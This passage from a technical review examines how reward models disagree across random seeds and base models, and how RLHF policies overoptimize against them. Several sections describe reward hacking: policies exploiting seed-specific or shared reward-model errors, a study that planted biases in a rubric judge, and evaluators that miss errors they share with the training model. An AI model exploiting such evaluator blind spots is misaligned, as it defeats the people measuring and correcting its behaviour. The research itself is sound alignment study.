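$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}.$$

Putting in the shares from the score table at $n=2$ gives 86% for models with the same pretraining seed and 78% for the rest, close to the observed rates of 85.9% and 78.1%. The scores and the choices are separate summaries of the same experiment, and they imply nearly the same correlations.

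Reward models with different pretraining seeds rank 22% of summary pairs in opposite orders when both summaries are drawn at random from the starting policy, before any optimization. Much of the disagreement is therefore present before the policy changes. The accuracy figures aren't enough to tell whether the reward models disagree more on these pairs than on held-out human comparisons. Eisenstein and colleagues also tracked agreement as RLHF changed the policy, and found that it fell.

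When two models pick different summaries, both choices may be good. Among 64 candidates, several may be nearly equal in quality, and the user loses nothing if one replaces another. The confirmed share of the score is therefore a better measure of how much the disagreement matters than the rate of identical choices.

### Larger reward models

The results for helpfulness were similar. The policy was a small PaLM 2 model, and $n$ went up to 32. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, the ranking model's average score rose from 0.588 to 2.293. Models with the same pretraining seed gave the chosen replies an average of 2.097, and models with different pretraining seeds gave them 1.963.

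The next table compares sizes at the largest $n$ for each task. The shares are again calculated from the published averages. Chance agreement is 1.6% for TL;DR and 3.1% for Helpfulness.

| Task and size | Share confirmed, same pretraining seed | Share confirmed, other | Same top answer, same pretraining seed | Same top answer, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 220 million | 0.94 | 0.80 | 59% | 30% |
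| TL;DR, 770 million | 0.92 | 0.74 | 55% | 26% |
| TL;DR, 3 billion | 0.89 | 0.76 | 43% | 26% |
| Helpfulness, 220 million | 0.92 | 0.78 | 55% | 32% |
| Helpfulness, 770 million | 0.90 | 0.79 | 51% | 32% |
| Helpfulness, 3 billion | 0.89 | 0.81 | 47% | 35% |

Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the gap does not disappear with scale. On TL;DR, the raw gap to models with another pretraining seed nearly doubles, from 0.283 at 220 million parameters to 0.532 at 3 billion, mostly because the larger models' scores have a wider range. The unconfirmed share of the gain rises from 20% to 26%, then falls to 24%. On Helpfulness, it falls slightly, from 22% to 19%.

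The balance between the two seeds changes more with model size. The fine-tuning seed's share of the variance rises from 6% to 11% on TL;DR and from 8% to 11% on Helpfulness, while the pretraining seed's share on Helpfulness falls from 14% to 8%. For the largest Helpfulness models, the fine-tuning seed therefore contributes more than the pretraining seed, although changing the pretraining seed still adds disagreement. Three sizes with five pretrainings each are too few to establish a trend, and the largest models are far smaller than current frontier models.

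The researchers released all 15 pretrained T5 models, following MultiBERTs, an earlier release that did the same for BERT. Anyone can now repeat the comparison without redoing the pretraining, though only with these models.

### Ten scoring heads on one Gemma model

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) compares ten identically configured reward models based on Gemma-2B, an open Google model. In one example, the ten models gave widely different scores to the same answer, which correctly named Jerry Siegel and Joe Shuster as the creators of Superman.

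The researchers call the ten models independently trained, but the models share almost all their weights. They fine-tuned one complete reward model on about 50,000 comparisons and stopped when its loss reached 0.3. They then froze the network, added nine more scoring heads, and trained all ten heads for half a pass through the data. Each head has 2,048 weights, so the ten models differ in only 20,480 of more than two billion weights. The researchers shared the network to save compute, since the complete model took 51 hours to train on four graphics processors and the ten heads took 7 hours.

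The test answers came from RewardBench, a public benchmark of prompts, each with one accepted and one rejected answer. The researchers computed the variance of the ten scores for each accepted answer. They report variances from 3 to 14, although a figure caption gives a maximum of 10. The mean variance was above 4 in each of the four categories. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024), by the same three authors, gives exact values and a score range of 1 to 20. On that scale, a variance of 4 is a standard deviation of two points.

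| Category | Mean variance of the accepted answer's score | Mean variance of accepted minus rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 |
| Chat-Hard | 4.95 | 0.80 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 |

The second column of variances is the one that matters for ranking, because the free constant $C(x)$ cancels in it. If each head's deviations on the two answers were unrelated, and rejected answers varied as much as accepted ones, the difference between the two scores would have about twice the variance of a single score. The actual variance is 28% of that for Chat, 14% for Safety, 8% for Chat-Hard and 1% for Reasoning. Most of the spread in the ten scores for the Superman answer could therefore be harmless.

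Banerjee and colleagues stress that some disagreement remains after the constant cancels. How often it changes a ranking depends on how far apart the answers' scores are. A standard deviation of 1.5 points, as in Chat, reverses few preferences if the accepted answer usually leads by five points, but many if it usually leads by one.

The design of the heads may explain why Reasoning is so low. Each head multiplies the same hidden state $z$ by its own weights $w_i$, so its score difference for two answers is

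$$w_i\cdot z_1 - w_i\cdot z_2 = w_i\cdot(z_1-z_2).$$

If the network encodes two answers almost identically, every head must give them almost the same score, so the heads can't disagree much about which is better. Ten networks fine-tuned separately could encode the answers differently, so they could disagree more.

The heads could also exaggerate the effect of a seed. The optimizer, AdamW, typically changes a weight by no more than about the learning rate in one step. With a learning rate that started at $10^{-5}$ and decayed over 2,060 steps, a weight could move by roughly 0.01. Common software defaults for a layer of this width draw the initial weights with a standard deviation of 0.01 to 0.02. Some of the spread may therefore come from random starting weights that training did not have time to correct.

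Many groups save compute by varying only part of the reward model between ensemble members. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty, includes ensembles of complete reward models trained from different seeds, as well as ensembles that vary only a linear head, a small network on top of the base model, or a low-rank adapter (a small set of trainable weights added to a frozen network). For the small networks, *RewardUQ* adds a penalty that keeps each one near its own random starting weights. A stronger penalty preserves more of the initial disagreement, so the developer partly chooses how much the members will differ. The spread among heads therefore depends on how the ensemble was built, and it doesn't estimate the spread that ten complete training runs would produce.

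### Disagreement as a guide to error

If reward models disagreed mainly where they were wrong, a developer could use their disagreement as a warning. Before the T5 study, Gleave and Irving (2022) tested whether they do in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. They started each reward model from the same pretrained model, gave it a new random final layer, and fine-tuned the entire network. In most ensembles, they also trained each member on its own random half of the comparisons.

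The first test measured accuracy in predicting human choices between summaries, using five seeds at each model size. All models had trained on summaries of Reddit posts. At 1.3 billion parameters, they averaged 64.8% on held-out Reddit comparisons and 65.9% on news summaries, which were not in their preference data. The published confidence intervals imply standard deviations across seeds of about 1.3 points on Reddit and 2.6 on news. At 117 million parameters the figures are 1.7 and 2.9, and at 417 million they are 2.4 and 4.0.

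The seed mattered more on the unfamiliar text at every model size, even for the largest models, whose average accuracy was no lower there. This is what we would expect from underspecification. The evidence is weak, because five runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, and the news set had only 2,284 comparisons against more than 50,000 for Reddit. The spread on Reddit is also well above the 0.3 to 0.8 points that Eisenstein and colleagues found on the same kind of summaries, even though Gleave and Irving never varied the pretraining. Whether models with different seeds reach equal accuracy evidently depends on how they are trained.

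To measure error directly, they trained one reward model on all the human comparisons and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth. They then trained an ensemble on part of the data, using labels sampled from those probabilities. For each pair of summaries, they compared the variance of the members' predictions with the distance between the ensemble's prediction and the truth.

Disagreement among the members on a pair of answers was only weakly related to their error on it. The rank correlation was 0.25 with 3 members and at most 0.36 with 42, which accounts for about 13% of the variance. Giving each member a different half of the data made no significant difference. In a separate experiment, labeling the comparisons on which the members disagreed most improved a reward model no more than labeling random ones.

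Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model, and they proposed pretraining several. The T5 results support part of that explanation. At 3 billion parameters on TL;DR, differences among the reward models account for about 11% of the variance in scores when only the fine-tuning seed varies, and about 24% when the pretraining seed varies too.

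The four-part split of a score suggests a further reason. The members' disagreement measures only the fine-tuning-seed error, and averaging 42 members removes nearly all of that error from the ensemble's prediction. All members share the remaining error, which includes whatever they inherited from their common base model. Disagreement can predict this shared error only if both happen to be large on the same answers. Adding members gives a better estimate of the disagreement but doesn't change what it measures. Pretraining several base models would turn part of the inherited error into visible disagreement, but the error $b$ common to all seeds would stay hidden.

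Comparisons on a fixed set of answers also miss rare errors. In the earlier example, one answer in 10,000 uses the overrated format, so the format has a 0.6% chance of appearing among 64 samples. Even if only one reward model overrated it, the confirmed shares and agreement rates would barely change, but RLHF could still make the format common.

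## Reward models built on different base models

Repeating pretraining is expensive, so most evidence on how it affects recent reward models comes from swapping one company's base model for another's, such as Google's Gemma for Meta's Llama. Swapping base models changes much more than using a new seed does. The companies use different training text, network designs and tokenizers, the programs that split text into the units (tokens) a model reads. Many reward models also start from an instruction-tuned version, which its developer has already trained to follow requests, so that stage differs too.

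### "Love" and "Freedom"

In an exhaustive token search, researchers give a reward model a prompt and score every token in its vocabulary as the whole reply. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) builds on a 2025 search of this kind, which covered ten leading open reward models. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, a Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest, while a Llama-based model from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

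The 2026 study tested the same ten models on 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. It used dictionaries that psychologists compiled for two groups of values. Agency words, such as "success" and "capability", concern individual goals, and communion words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships. On prompts asking for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. Both differences reversed on prompts asking for the worst thing.

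The group averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart (Cohen's $d$ of 0.40 to 0.43). The groups therefore overlap a lot: if the rankings were normally distributed, a random ranking from the higher group would beat a random ranking from the lower group about 61% of the time. Even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, with averages of 3.67 and 2.33. The Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and 0 agency words.

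The ten models do not isolate the effect of the base model. They come from only five developers, and three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the six Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion. The results for a second dictionary, of moral terms, were harder to interpret. Llama-based models ranked words about authority higher than Gemma-based models did, both as the best thing and as the worst thing. A model that valued authority more should have ranked those words lower as the worst thing, so part of that difference may not reflect values.

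### The same difference before preference training

Christian and colleagues then looked for the difference in the language models themselves by comparing the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assign to 82 agency and communion nouns as answers. Both the instruction-tuned versions and the versions that had only been pretrained showed the same pattern as the reward models.

They also expressed the difference between two language models as a reward. The optimal RLHF policy is proportional to $\pi_0\,e^{r/\lambda}$, and solving that formula for the reward gives

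$$r(x,y) = \lambda \log\frac{\pi_2(y|x)}{\pi_1(y|x)} + C(x).$$

The log-ratio of model 2's token probabilities to model 1's is the reward that would turn model 1 into model 2 if model 1 were optimized against it. However, this ratio can be large even for tokens that neither model is likely to write. If model 1 gives a junk token a probability of one in a trillion and model 2 gives it one in a billion, the log-ratio is 6.9. A word whose probability rises from 10% to 40% has a log-ratio of only 1.4. The researchers therefore multiplied each log-ratio by the token's average probability under the two models, which gives the ordinary word 0.35 and the junk token almost zero.

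On the "greatest thing ever" prompt, "Freedom" had the highest weighted score of any token for turning Gemma 2 2B into Llama 3.2 3B. "Love" had the second lowest, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally widened with model size.

### How much preference data narrows the gap

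To control for the training process, Christian and colleagues fine-tuned their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same data and settings. They trained a low-rank adapter on each for two passes through the data and measured token scores every 1,000 steps.

In training on about 77,000 comparisons from Skywork, a public preference dataset, the gap was widest at the first measurement, narrowed until the fourth, and then stayed roughly constant until training ended at step 9,578. At 16 comparisons per step, the first pass through the data ends near step 4,800, so the narrowing had stopped before training repeated any comparison.

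The researchers also trained on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 comparisons from Unified Feedback, a separate dataset. The amount of data affected the results, but its source made little difference. They conclude that mitigating the difference between Llama and Gemma takes roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. They show the remaining gap in a chart of word ranks but don't give the reduction as a percentage. Larger datasets also meant more training steps, about 13,000 for the largest compared with 1,600 for the smallest, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of more data from that of longer training.

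The 100,000 figure doesn't apply to other base models. In an exploratory run, reward models built on Qwen2.5-3B favored communion even more than the Gemma-based ones, and their difference from the Llama-based models did not narrow over 106,000 Skywork comparisons. A large gap also remained between two public reward models, one built on Llama and the other on Gemma, trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. Their training included a penalty that preserves the base model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its preferences.

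These runs don't measure the effect of the seed. The researchers fixed the random seeds for reproducibility and report no repeats with different ones. Finding the same direction with several datasets makes it less likely that the result came from one particular seed, but we don't know how much two Llama-based models trained with different seeds would have differed. The difference could be substantial, because single-word answers are off-distribution for a reward model trained mostly on full replies. Christian and colleagues note that the 2025 study found similar patterns in answers of several tokens, which is some evidence that the result isn't limited to single words.

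### Answers from a reward model's own base

The base model also affects how reward models score whole answers, though apparently only slightly. In *RewardBench 2*, a successor to the RewardBench benchmark, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) compared how reward models scored eight language models' answers to 977 prompts. Reward models tended to favor answers from the model they were built on. Answer quality alone doesn't explain this, because if one language model wrote better answers, reward models from every base should favor it.

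The researchers call this preference slight but statistically significant, and they plot its size without stating a number. Their error bars show the spread among all reward models with the same base, which reflects differences in training data, settings and seeds.

Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models, and their results table includes two pairs with identical listed settings, which presumably differ only in seed. Benchmark accuracy differs by about one percentage point within each pair (60.0 against 59.1, and 72.9 against 71.9), which gives a rough idea of seed variation.

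The base model made a larger difference on some skills. The next table gives the percentage accuracy at picking the correct answer out of four. Tulu 3 8B here means the model after the first stage of the Tulu 3 recipe, which trains it on example answers.

| Skill and base model | Tulu preference data | Skywork data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality, Tulu 3 8B | 74.3 | 62.9 | 73.3 |
| Factuality, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 75.4 | 62.5 | 74.3 |
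| Factuality, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 69.1 | 60.6 | 74.7 |
| Math, Tulu 3 8B | 62.3 | 60.7 | 57.9 |
| Math, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 63.9 | 66.7 | 61.7 |
| Math, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 64.5 | 71.6 | 71.6 |

On factuality, the preference data matter more than the base model. Switching from Tulu to Skywork data lowers every base model's score by at least 8 points, while training on both datasets puts the three within 1.4 points of each other. On math, the Qwen-based model leads by about 10 points when trained on both datasets. Each score is from the best of several runs with different settings and seeds, so the table doesn't show the variation between runs. The math test has only 183 questions, so each score on it has a standard error of about 3.5 points.

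Malik and colleagues also used reward models to train a policy with PPO, starting from Tulu 3 8B, and found that the reward model's base mattered a great deal. Three of their reward models were trained with the same preference data, learning rate and number of passes over the data. The two built on Tulu 3 8B produced policies that averaged 59.5 and 60.3 on nine tasks, up from 54.1 before PPO. The one built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct produced a policy that averaged only 56.4, although it had the highest benchmark accuracy of the three reward models.

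In best-of-16 with the same starting policy, that reward model did slightly better than the other two, so it was not generally worse at judging Tulu's answers. The problem appeared only when training changed the policy, and the paper doesn't establish why. Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct descend from the same pretrained model, so the difference must come from what their developers did after pretraining. The choice of base model can therefore matter even when the pretraining is the same.

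### Preference data that made base models more alike

Preference training can also remove differences between base models. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) gave a reward model two copies of an answer that differed only in a short opening statement, such as "I am a woman." or "I am a man.", and recorded which copy it preferred. An unbiased model would choose each copy half the time.

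They first tested the base models without any preference training. They asked each model which of the two responses was better and compared the probabilities it gave to "1" and "2" as the reply. Each base model had its own pattern of preferences. For example, Flan-T5-Large strongly preferred "white" to "hispanic", while Falcon-7B preferred "hispanic" to "white".

The researchers then trained reward models on Reddit answers ranked by upvotes, and the models' prefix preferences became more similar. Excluding the smallest model, which had low accuracy, every reward model preferred the "woman" prefix to both the "man" prefix and no prefix. The models agreed less consistently on the racial prefixes but usually ranked "black" first. A Llama 2 7B reward model trained on legal advice scored the same answer higher with the "woman" prefix than without a prefix 98.8% of the time. Adding that prefix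 to the worse of two different answers lowered the model's accuracy by 18 percentage points.

The direction of the bias depended on the dataset. Reward models trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, where language models wrote the answers, generally gave the highest scores when there was no prefix, and usually scored "white" above "black". Kumar and colleagues conclude that these biases come mainly from the preference data.

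The base models still affected the size of the bias. Across seven base models trained on the legal-advice data, the gender win rates differed from 50% by an average of 36 to 48 points, depending on the model. The evidence for convergence also has limits. Some of the change may come from the method, because the test before training used a written question and the test after training used a learned score. The reward models also read both answers together, whereas a standard reward model scores each answer alone. The base models are older than those of Christian and colleagues, and the paper reports no comparison across seeds.

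### How both results can hold

These findings are compatible if preference data override the base model on features that the comparisons address and leave its influence in place elsewhere. A simplified reward model shows how this could work. Suppose the network is frozen and only the scoring head learns, by plain gradient descent. Each training step moves the head's weights toward the accepted answer's hidden state $z^+$ and away from the rejected answer's hidden state $z^-$. If the head starts at $w_0$, the final score difference between answers A and B is

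$$w_0\cdot(z_A - z_B) + \sum_j a_j\,(z_j^+ - z_j^-)\cdot(z_A - z_B),$$

where $j$ runs over the training comparisons and $a_j$ is a positive number that records how much comparison $j$ moved the weights.

The preference data determine which comparisons enter the sum and which answer in each counts as accepted. The base model determines the hidden states, and therefore how closely the difference between A and B resembles each training comparison. The fine-tuning seed sets $w_0$ and slightly changes the $a_j$ by changing the order of the data.

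Suppose A and B differ only in a prefix, and many training comparisons depend on a similar difference. The terms from those comparisons are then large and mostly have the same sign, whatever the base model. If A is "Freedom" and B is "Love", few training comparisons may be directly relevant. The sum then consists of many small terms from incidental resemblances, which differ between Llama and Gemma.

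An experiment by Kumar and colleagues supports the first half of this account. They added copies of each training example with random identity prefixes and kept the human label unchanged, so the label didn't depend on the prefix. A Llama 2 7B reward model trained on this data had almost no preference between "man" and "woman", though it did prefer answers with no prefix. Its accuracy on ordinary comparisons barely changed.

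The second half has less support. Nobody has counted how many comparisons in Skywork or Unified Feedback concern agency and communion. A direct test would add comparisons about those values to one training set and the same number of unrelated comparisons to another, then check which set closes the gap faster. The formula also leaves out changes to the network itself, although both groups let the network change during training.

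### Why a base-model swap does not measure a seed

In the 2025 token search, the choice of base model explained 27% of the variance in how much pairs of reward models differed in ranking tokens. In the seed-controlled comparison of T5 models, the pretraining seed explained 13% of the variance in scores for full summaries. These figures are not comparable, because they measure different kinds of variance and changing the base model changes much more than the seed.

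It is also unclear whether the preference for "Freedom" would reappear if Meta pretrained Llama again from another seed. The 21 pairings suggest that it would, since one seed could hardly produce the same result across so many sizes and releases. In that case, everyone who builds on Llama shares the error, if it is an error. Comparison with a reward model built on Gemma or Qwen could reveal it, but the disagreement would not show which model was wrong.

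## Policies trained against one reward model and scored by others

Reward models can disagree about an answer without any policy exploiting the disagreement. To measure exploitation, researchers train a policy against one reward model and have its answers scored by another reward model, a much larger one, a prompted language model or a group of people. The choice of scorer determines which errors show up.

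### Two halves of the preference data

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) split Anthropic's preference data in half and trained separate reward models on each half. They then trained policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, against a reward model from the first half, and used reward models from the second half only to score the policies' answers.

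When both reward models had 52 billion parameters, their scores for the policy stayed close for about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave the policy a higher average score than the other one did. Small reward models were easier to exploit, and policies trained against them eventually scored poorly with the 52-billion-parameter model.

The two largest reward models were the same size and had the same amount of data, so the gap between them can't come from one being weaker. Under the correlation rule, the second model's gain is a fixed fraction of the first's, so the gap should open at the start and widen steadily. A gap that appears late suggests that the two models agreed less as the policy moved away from its starting point. This is only suggestive, because a small early gap is hard to see on a chart. The researchers aligned the scores only by subtracting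 each model's average, so a difference in scale could hide or exaggerate a gap.

Eisenstein and colleagues argue that the design may understate exploitation, because both reward models came from base models with the same pretraining data. If the policy exploits an error inherited from pretraining, the second model may reward it as well. Bai and colleagues themselves warned that their two reward models might fail in the same places. Among the largest T5 reward models, changing the pretraining seed as well as the fine-tuning seed roughly doubled the unconfirmed share of the best-of-n gain. The design may also overstate exploitation, because training the reward models on different halves of the data can add disagreement that changing the seed would not.

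They also had people compare versions of a later policy from different points in its training. The reward model predicted a much larger improvement than people's choices showed, but much of the gap arose because the test conversations differed from those in training. During training, the policy added one reply to an existing conversation, whereas in the human test the competing models wrote every assistant turn. When the reward model scored the conversations from the human test, its prediction was much closer to people's choices. A gap between two evaluations can therefore be attributed entirely to reward-model error only if both use the same prompts and answers.

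### A large reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues avoided the cost of human judgments by treating one 6-billion-parameter reward model, the gold model, as the truth. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, preferring whichever it scored higher, and they trained smaller reward models on 90% of those labels. The labels had no rater noise, so any gap between a small model's score and the gold score came from what the small model had failed to learn. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), which uses the same design, the gold model is normally much larger because human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture fully.

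Using up to 1,000 answers per prompt, Gao and colleagues chose a formula for how the gold score rises and falls under best-of-n sampling. The formula still held when they tested it with 60,000 answers per prompt. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Above that number, more data raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, but Aouad and colleagues note that the study found no explicit formula for the effect of data.

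Policy size had little effect on overoptimization. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between the two reward models' scores was nearly the same. Gao and colleagues tested only these two policy sizes, and they warned that the pattern might not hold if policies became capable of deliberately manipulating a reward model.

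A falling gold score shows that the policy exploited an error, but not whether the error was specific to one seed or shared by every small reward model. At least one of the paper's charts averages over several seeds instead of comparing them. The gold model and the small ones all came from the GPT-3 family, and Gao and colleagues list correlation between reward models as one reason the results might not carry over to human raters. If the gold model overrates an answer, this design treats the inflated score as the answer's true quality.

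### Rank correlation during RLHF

Eisenstein and colleagues used the T5 reward models to track disagreement between seeds while a policy trained. On TL;DR, they sampled five summaries per validation post every 2,000 steps of a 20,000-step run. For each pair of reward models, they calculated the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if both models rank the five summaries in the same order and averages 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

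The correlation fell during training, most at low values of $\lambda$, where the policy can move furthest. It was also much lower for reward models with different pretraining seeds than for those with the same seed. The paper plots these results as curves and gives no exact values.

This test covers answers that best-of-n cannot reach, because best-of-64 can pick only from 64 summaries that the original policy wrote. RLHF changes the policy itself, and in these experiments it moved the policy much further from its starting point. By the end, the five summaries could be of a kind that the original policy would almost never write.

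The Gaussian model does not predict the fall. In that model, RLHF shifts the distribution of scores upward without narrowing it, and the correlation between two reward models stays at $\rho$. The difference has two likely explanations, and the chart isn't enough to distinguish them.

The correlation between reward models' scores can fall during policy training because the models disagree more about unfamiliar summaries or because the summaries become more alike. If the common part of the scores has variance 0.76 and the seed-specific part 0.24, the correlation is 0.76. If training then halves the common variance among the policy's answers but leaves the seed-specific variance unchanged, the correlation falls to $0.38/0.62 = 0.61$. RLHF tends to make a policy's answers less varied, as Bai and colleagues observed.

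The averages also combine pairs that include the reward model used in training with pairs that don't. If the policy is learning errors specific to that model, the model's agreement with the others should fall more than the others' agreement with each other. Reporting the two kinds of pair separately would test this directly.

### Scores from a larger evaluator

Rank correlation measures agreement between reward models. To measure whether the policy improved, Eisenstein and colleagues fine-tuned T5-XXL, a public model with about 11 billion parameters, on the same preference data and used it as an evaluator. The table gives the evaluator's average scores for policies trained against a single reward model. Lower values of $\lambda$ allow more optimization.

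| Task and $\lambda$ | 220-million reward model | 770-million | 3-billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 0.5 | −0.966 | −0.791 | −0.736 |
| TL;DR, 0.3 | −0.783 | −0.387 | −0.299 |
| TL;DR, 0.1 | −0.397 | 0.758 | 0.787 |
| TL;DR, 0.03 | −0.458 | 1.511 | 1.590 |
| TL;DR, 0.01 | −1.784 | 1.429 | 1.728 |
| Helpfulness, 0.3 | 0.636 | 0.661 | 0.759 |
| Helpfulness, 0.1 | 1.432 | 1.478 | 1.594 |
| Helpfulness, 0.05 | 1.028 | 1.834 | 2.024 |
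| Helpfulness, 0.025 | −0.349 | 1.511 | 2.321 |
| Helpfulness, 0.01 | | | 2.245 |

Policies can be optimized further against larger reward models before their scores fall. On Helpfulness, the score peaks at $\lambda=0.1$ with the smallest reward model, 0.05 with the middle one and 0.025 with the largest. With the smallest, loosening $\lambda$ from 0.05 to 0.025 lowers the score from 1.028 to −0.349. On TL;DR, this evaluator's score for the policy trained against the largest reward model is still rising at the loosest setting.

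The policy that scores −1.784 on TL;DR is probably worse than the one training started from. The paper doesn't list the starting score, but we can estimate it using the Gaussian model, in which gains are proportional to $1/\lambda$. Extending the line through the results at $\lambda=0.3$ and $\lambda=0.5$ back to $1/\lambda=0$ gives a starting score between −1.2 and −1.4, depending on the reward model.

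The same 220-million-parameter reward models were useful for best-of-n. When they were used to pick the best of 64 summaries, the chosen summaries got an average score of −0.244 from the evaluator and scored higher than the starting policy's summaries 68.5% of the time. No RLHF setting in the table did that well with a reward model of this size. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, RLHF did better, reaching 1.728 against 0.585 for best-of-64.

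The table does not include the spread across seeds. If the reward model from each seed has its own exploitable errors, some policies might collapse at a given $\lambda$ while others keep improving, and an average would not show the difference.

### When the evaluator has the same errors

T5-XXL was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models it was used to check. Its separate pretraining and larger size don't remove biases learned from that data. If longer summaries usually won in the comparisons, both the reward model and the evaluator may overrate length. The policy then writes longer summaries, and both scores go up.

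On Helpfulness, the evaluator was only slightly more accurate than the 3-billion-parameter reward models, choosing the preferred answer in 71.5% of held-out pairs, compared with 69.2% for the reward models. Its lead was larger on TL;DR, at 79.5% to 71.4%.

Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also prompted PaLM 2-Large, a Google model that had not been trained on these preferences, to choose between the trained policy's answer and the starting policy's. To reduce the effect of presentation order, they showed each pair in both orders, sampled eight choices per order and took the majority. Because of the cost, they ran this test only for the 3-billion-parameter reward models.

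Evaluation with PaLM 2 showed more overoptimization than evaluation with T5-XXL. In the PaLM 2 comparisons, RLHF policies won less often as they moved further from their starting point. The researchers conclude that an evaluator trained on the same preferences can overestimate a policy's quality. PaLM 2's judgments are not ground truth either, since a prompted model also has biases and nobody checked these policies with human raters. Part of the difference may also come from measuring win rate instead of average score, because a policy can raise its average with large gains on a few prompts while losing on most of the others.

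This problem persists in newer forms of training, where a language model judge checks each answer against a list of criteria called a rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) evaluates the policy every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. The researchers check whether the two scores diverge but don't interpret the size of the gap, because a constant bias in either judge would shift the gap without changing its trend. But comparing trends doesn't protect against an error that both judges make. If both overrate confident wording and the policy becomes more confident, both scores rise without diverging.

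An evaluator that doesn't rely on learned preferences avoids much of this difficulty. *SeekJudge* (2026) trained agents to carry out tasks on a computer and compared each reward model's verdicts with rule-based checks from OSWorld, a benchmark of such tasks. Over 75 training steps, the part of the rise in the pass rate that the rules did not confirm averaged 4.2 percentage points with the SeekJudge reward model, 2.9 with OS-Themis and 25.0 with CUAJudge. OS-Themis was stricter than the rules throughout, so even a strict reward model can show gains that the rules don't confirm. Rule-based checks only work for tasks whose success a program can verify, and a program can't verify most of what people want from a summary or a conversation.

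### Seed-specific error and its rivals

Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that a policy becomes highly tuned to the particular reward model it trains against. The low scores from T5-XXL fit that claim, but they also fit two other explanations. Small reward models may score responses inaccurately whatever their seed, or the policy may exploit an error that all the reward models make.

The results at $\lambda=0.1$ on TL;DR suggest that small reward models measure quality poorly. The policy trained against a 220-million-parameter model scores −0.397, while the one trained against a 3-billion-parameter model scores 0.787. Differences between seeds probably don't explain the gap, because in best-of-64 the share of the gain that was missing under reward models from other seeds was about the same for small models as for large ones. Averaging five small models with different pretraining seeds also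 hardly changes the score at this setting.

The collapse at $\lambda=0.01$ is different because averaging the five small models helps considerably, which suggests that the policy was exploiting seed-specific errors that appear only far from the starting policy. But averaging doesn't bring the score above zero, so weaknesses the models share remain part of the explanation. PaLM 2's disagreement with T5-XXL is a sign of errors that come from the preference data and persist when the seed changes.

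A more controlled experiment shows that policies do find errors peculiar to one evaluator. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted biases in a judge, including preferences for certain wording and for answers that praise themselves. After some training, the biased judge's score kept rising while a score free of those biases leveled off or fell. Because the researchers planted the biases, they knew what the policy was exploiting. Some biases were harder for the policy to discover than others. The damage was easy to miss because some affected policies barely declined on Arena-Hard, a general test of chat answers, even though the affected policies did worse on benchmarks close to their training task.

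Planted biases are simpler than the differences between two seeds, so this supports the mechanism but doesn't show how large its effect is. The effect hasn't been measured for RLHF. It could be measured by scoring the trained policy's answers with other reward models of the same size and comparing their average gain with the training model's gain, as Eisenstein and colleagues did for best-of-n. They had the models needed to do this for RLHF but published only the rank correlations. Seed-specific exploitation is therefore well supported, but we don't know what fraction of the overoptimization it causes.

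### Retraining on the new policy's answers

A reward model makes errors partly because its training data contain nothing like the optimized policy's answers. Iterated RLHF addresses this by collecting preferences on those answers, training a new reward model and optimizing again. The new labels can correct an error whether it appears with one seed or all of them, if the people or model supplying the labels recognize it.

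Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. One round of optimization over a distance $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ gives a gold score of $d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$. If $k$ rounds each cover a distance $d/k$, the total is

$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha-\beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k).$$

The gain from iterating is $\beta d\log k$, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. The prediction assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the same in every round and that distances add across rounds. It also leaves the $\alpha$ term unchanged, because even a retrained reward model has some random error.

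Bai and colleagues tested whether the new data helped beyond simply adding more comparisons. They trained two 52-billion-parameter policies, each using about 44,000 comparisons. The first used only their original collection, while the second drew equally from the original data, answers picked by best-of-n, and answers from earlier RLHF policies. People clearly preferred the second policy. The comparisons also got harder as the answers improved. The final reward model was right on 74% of the original pairs but only 67% of those from RLHF policies.

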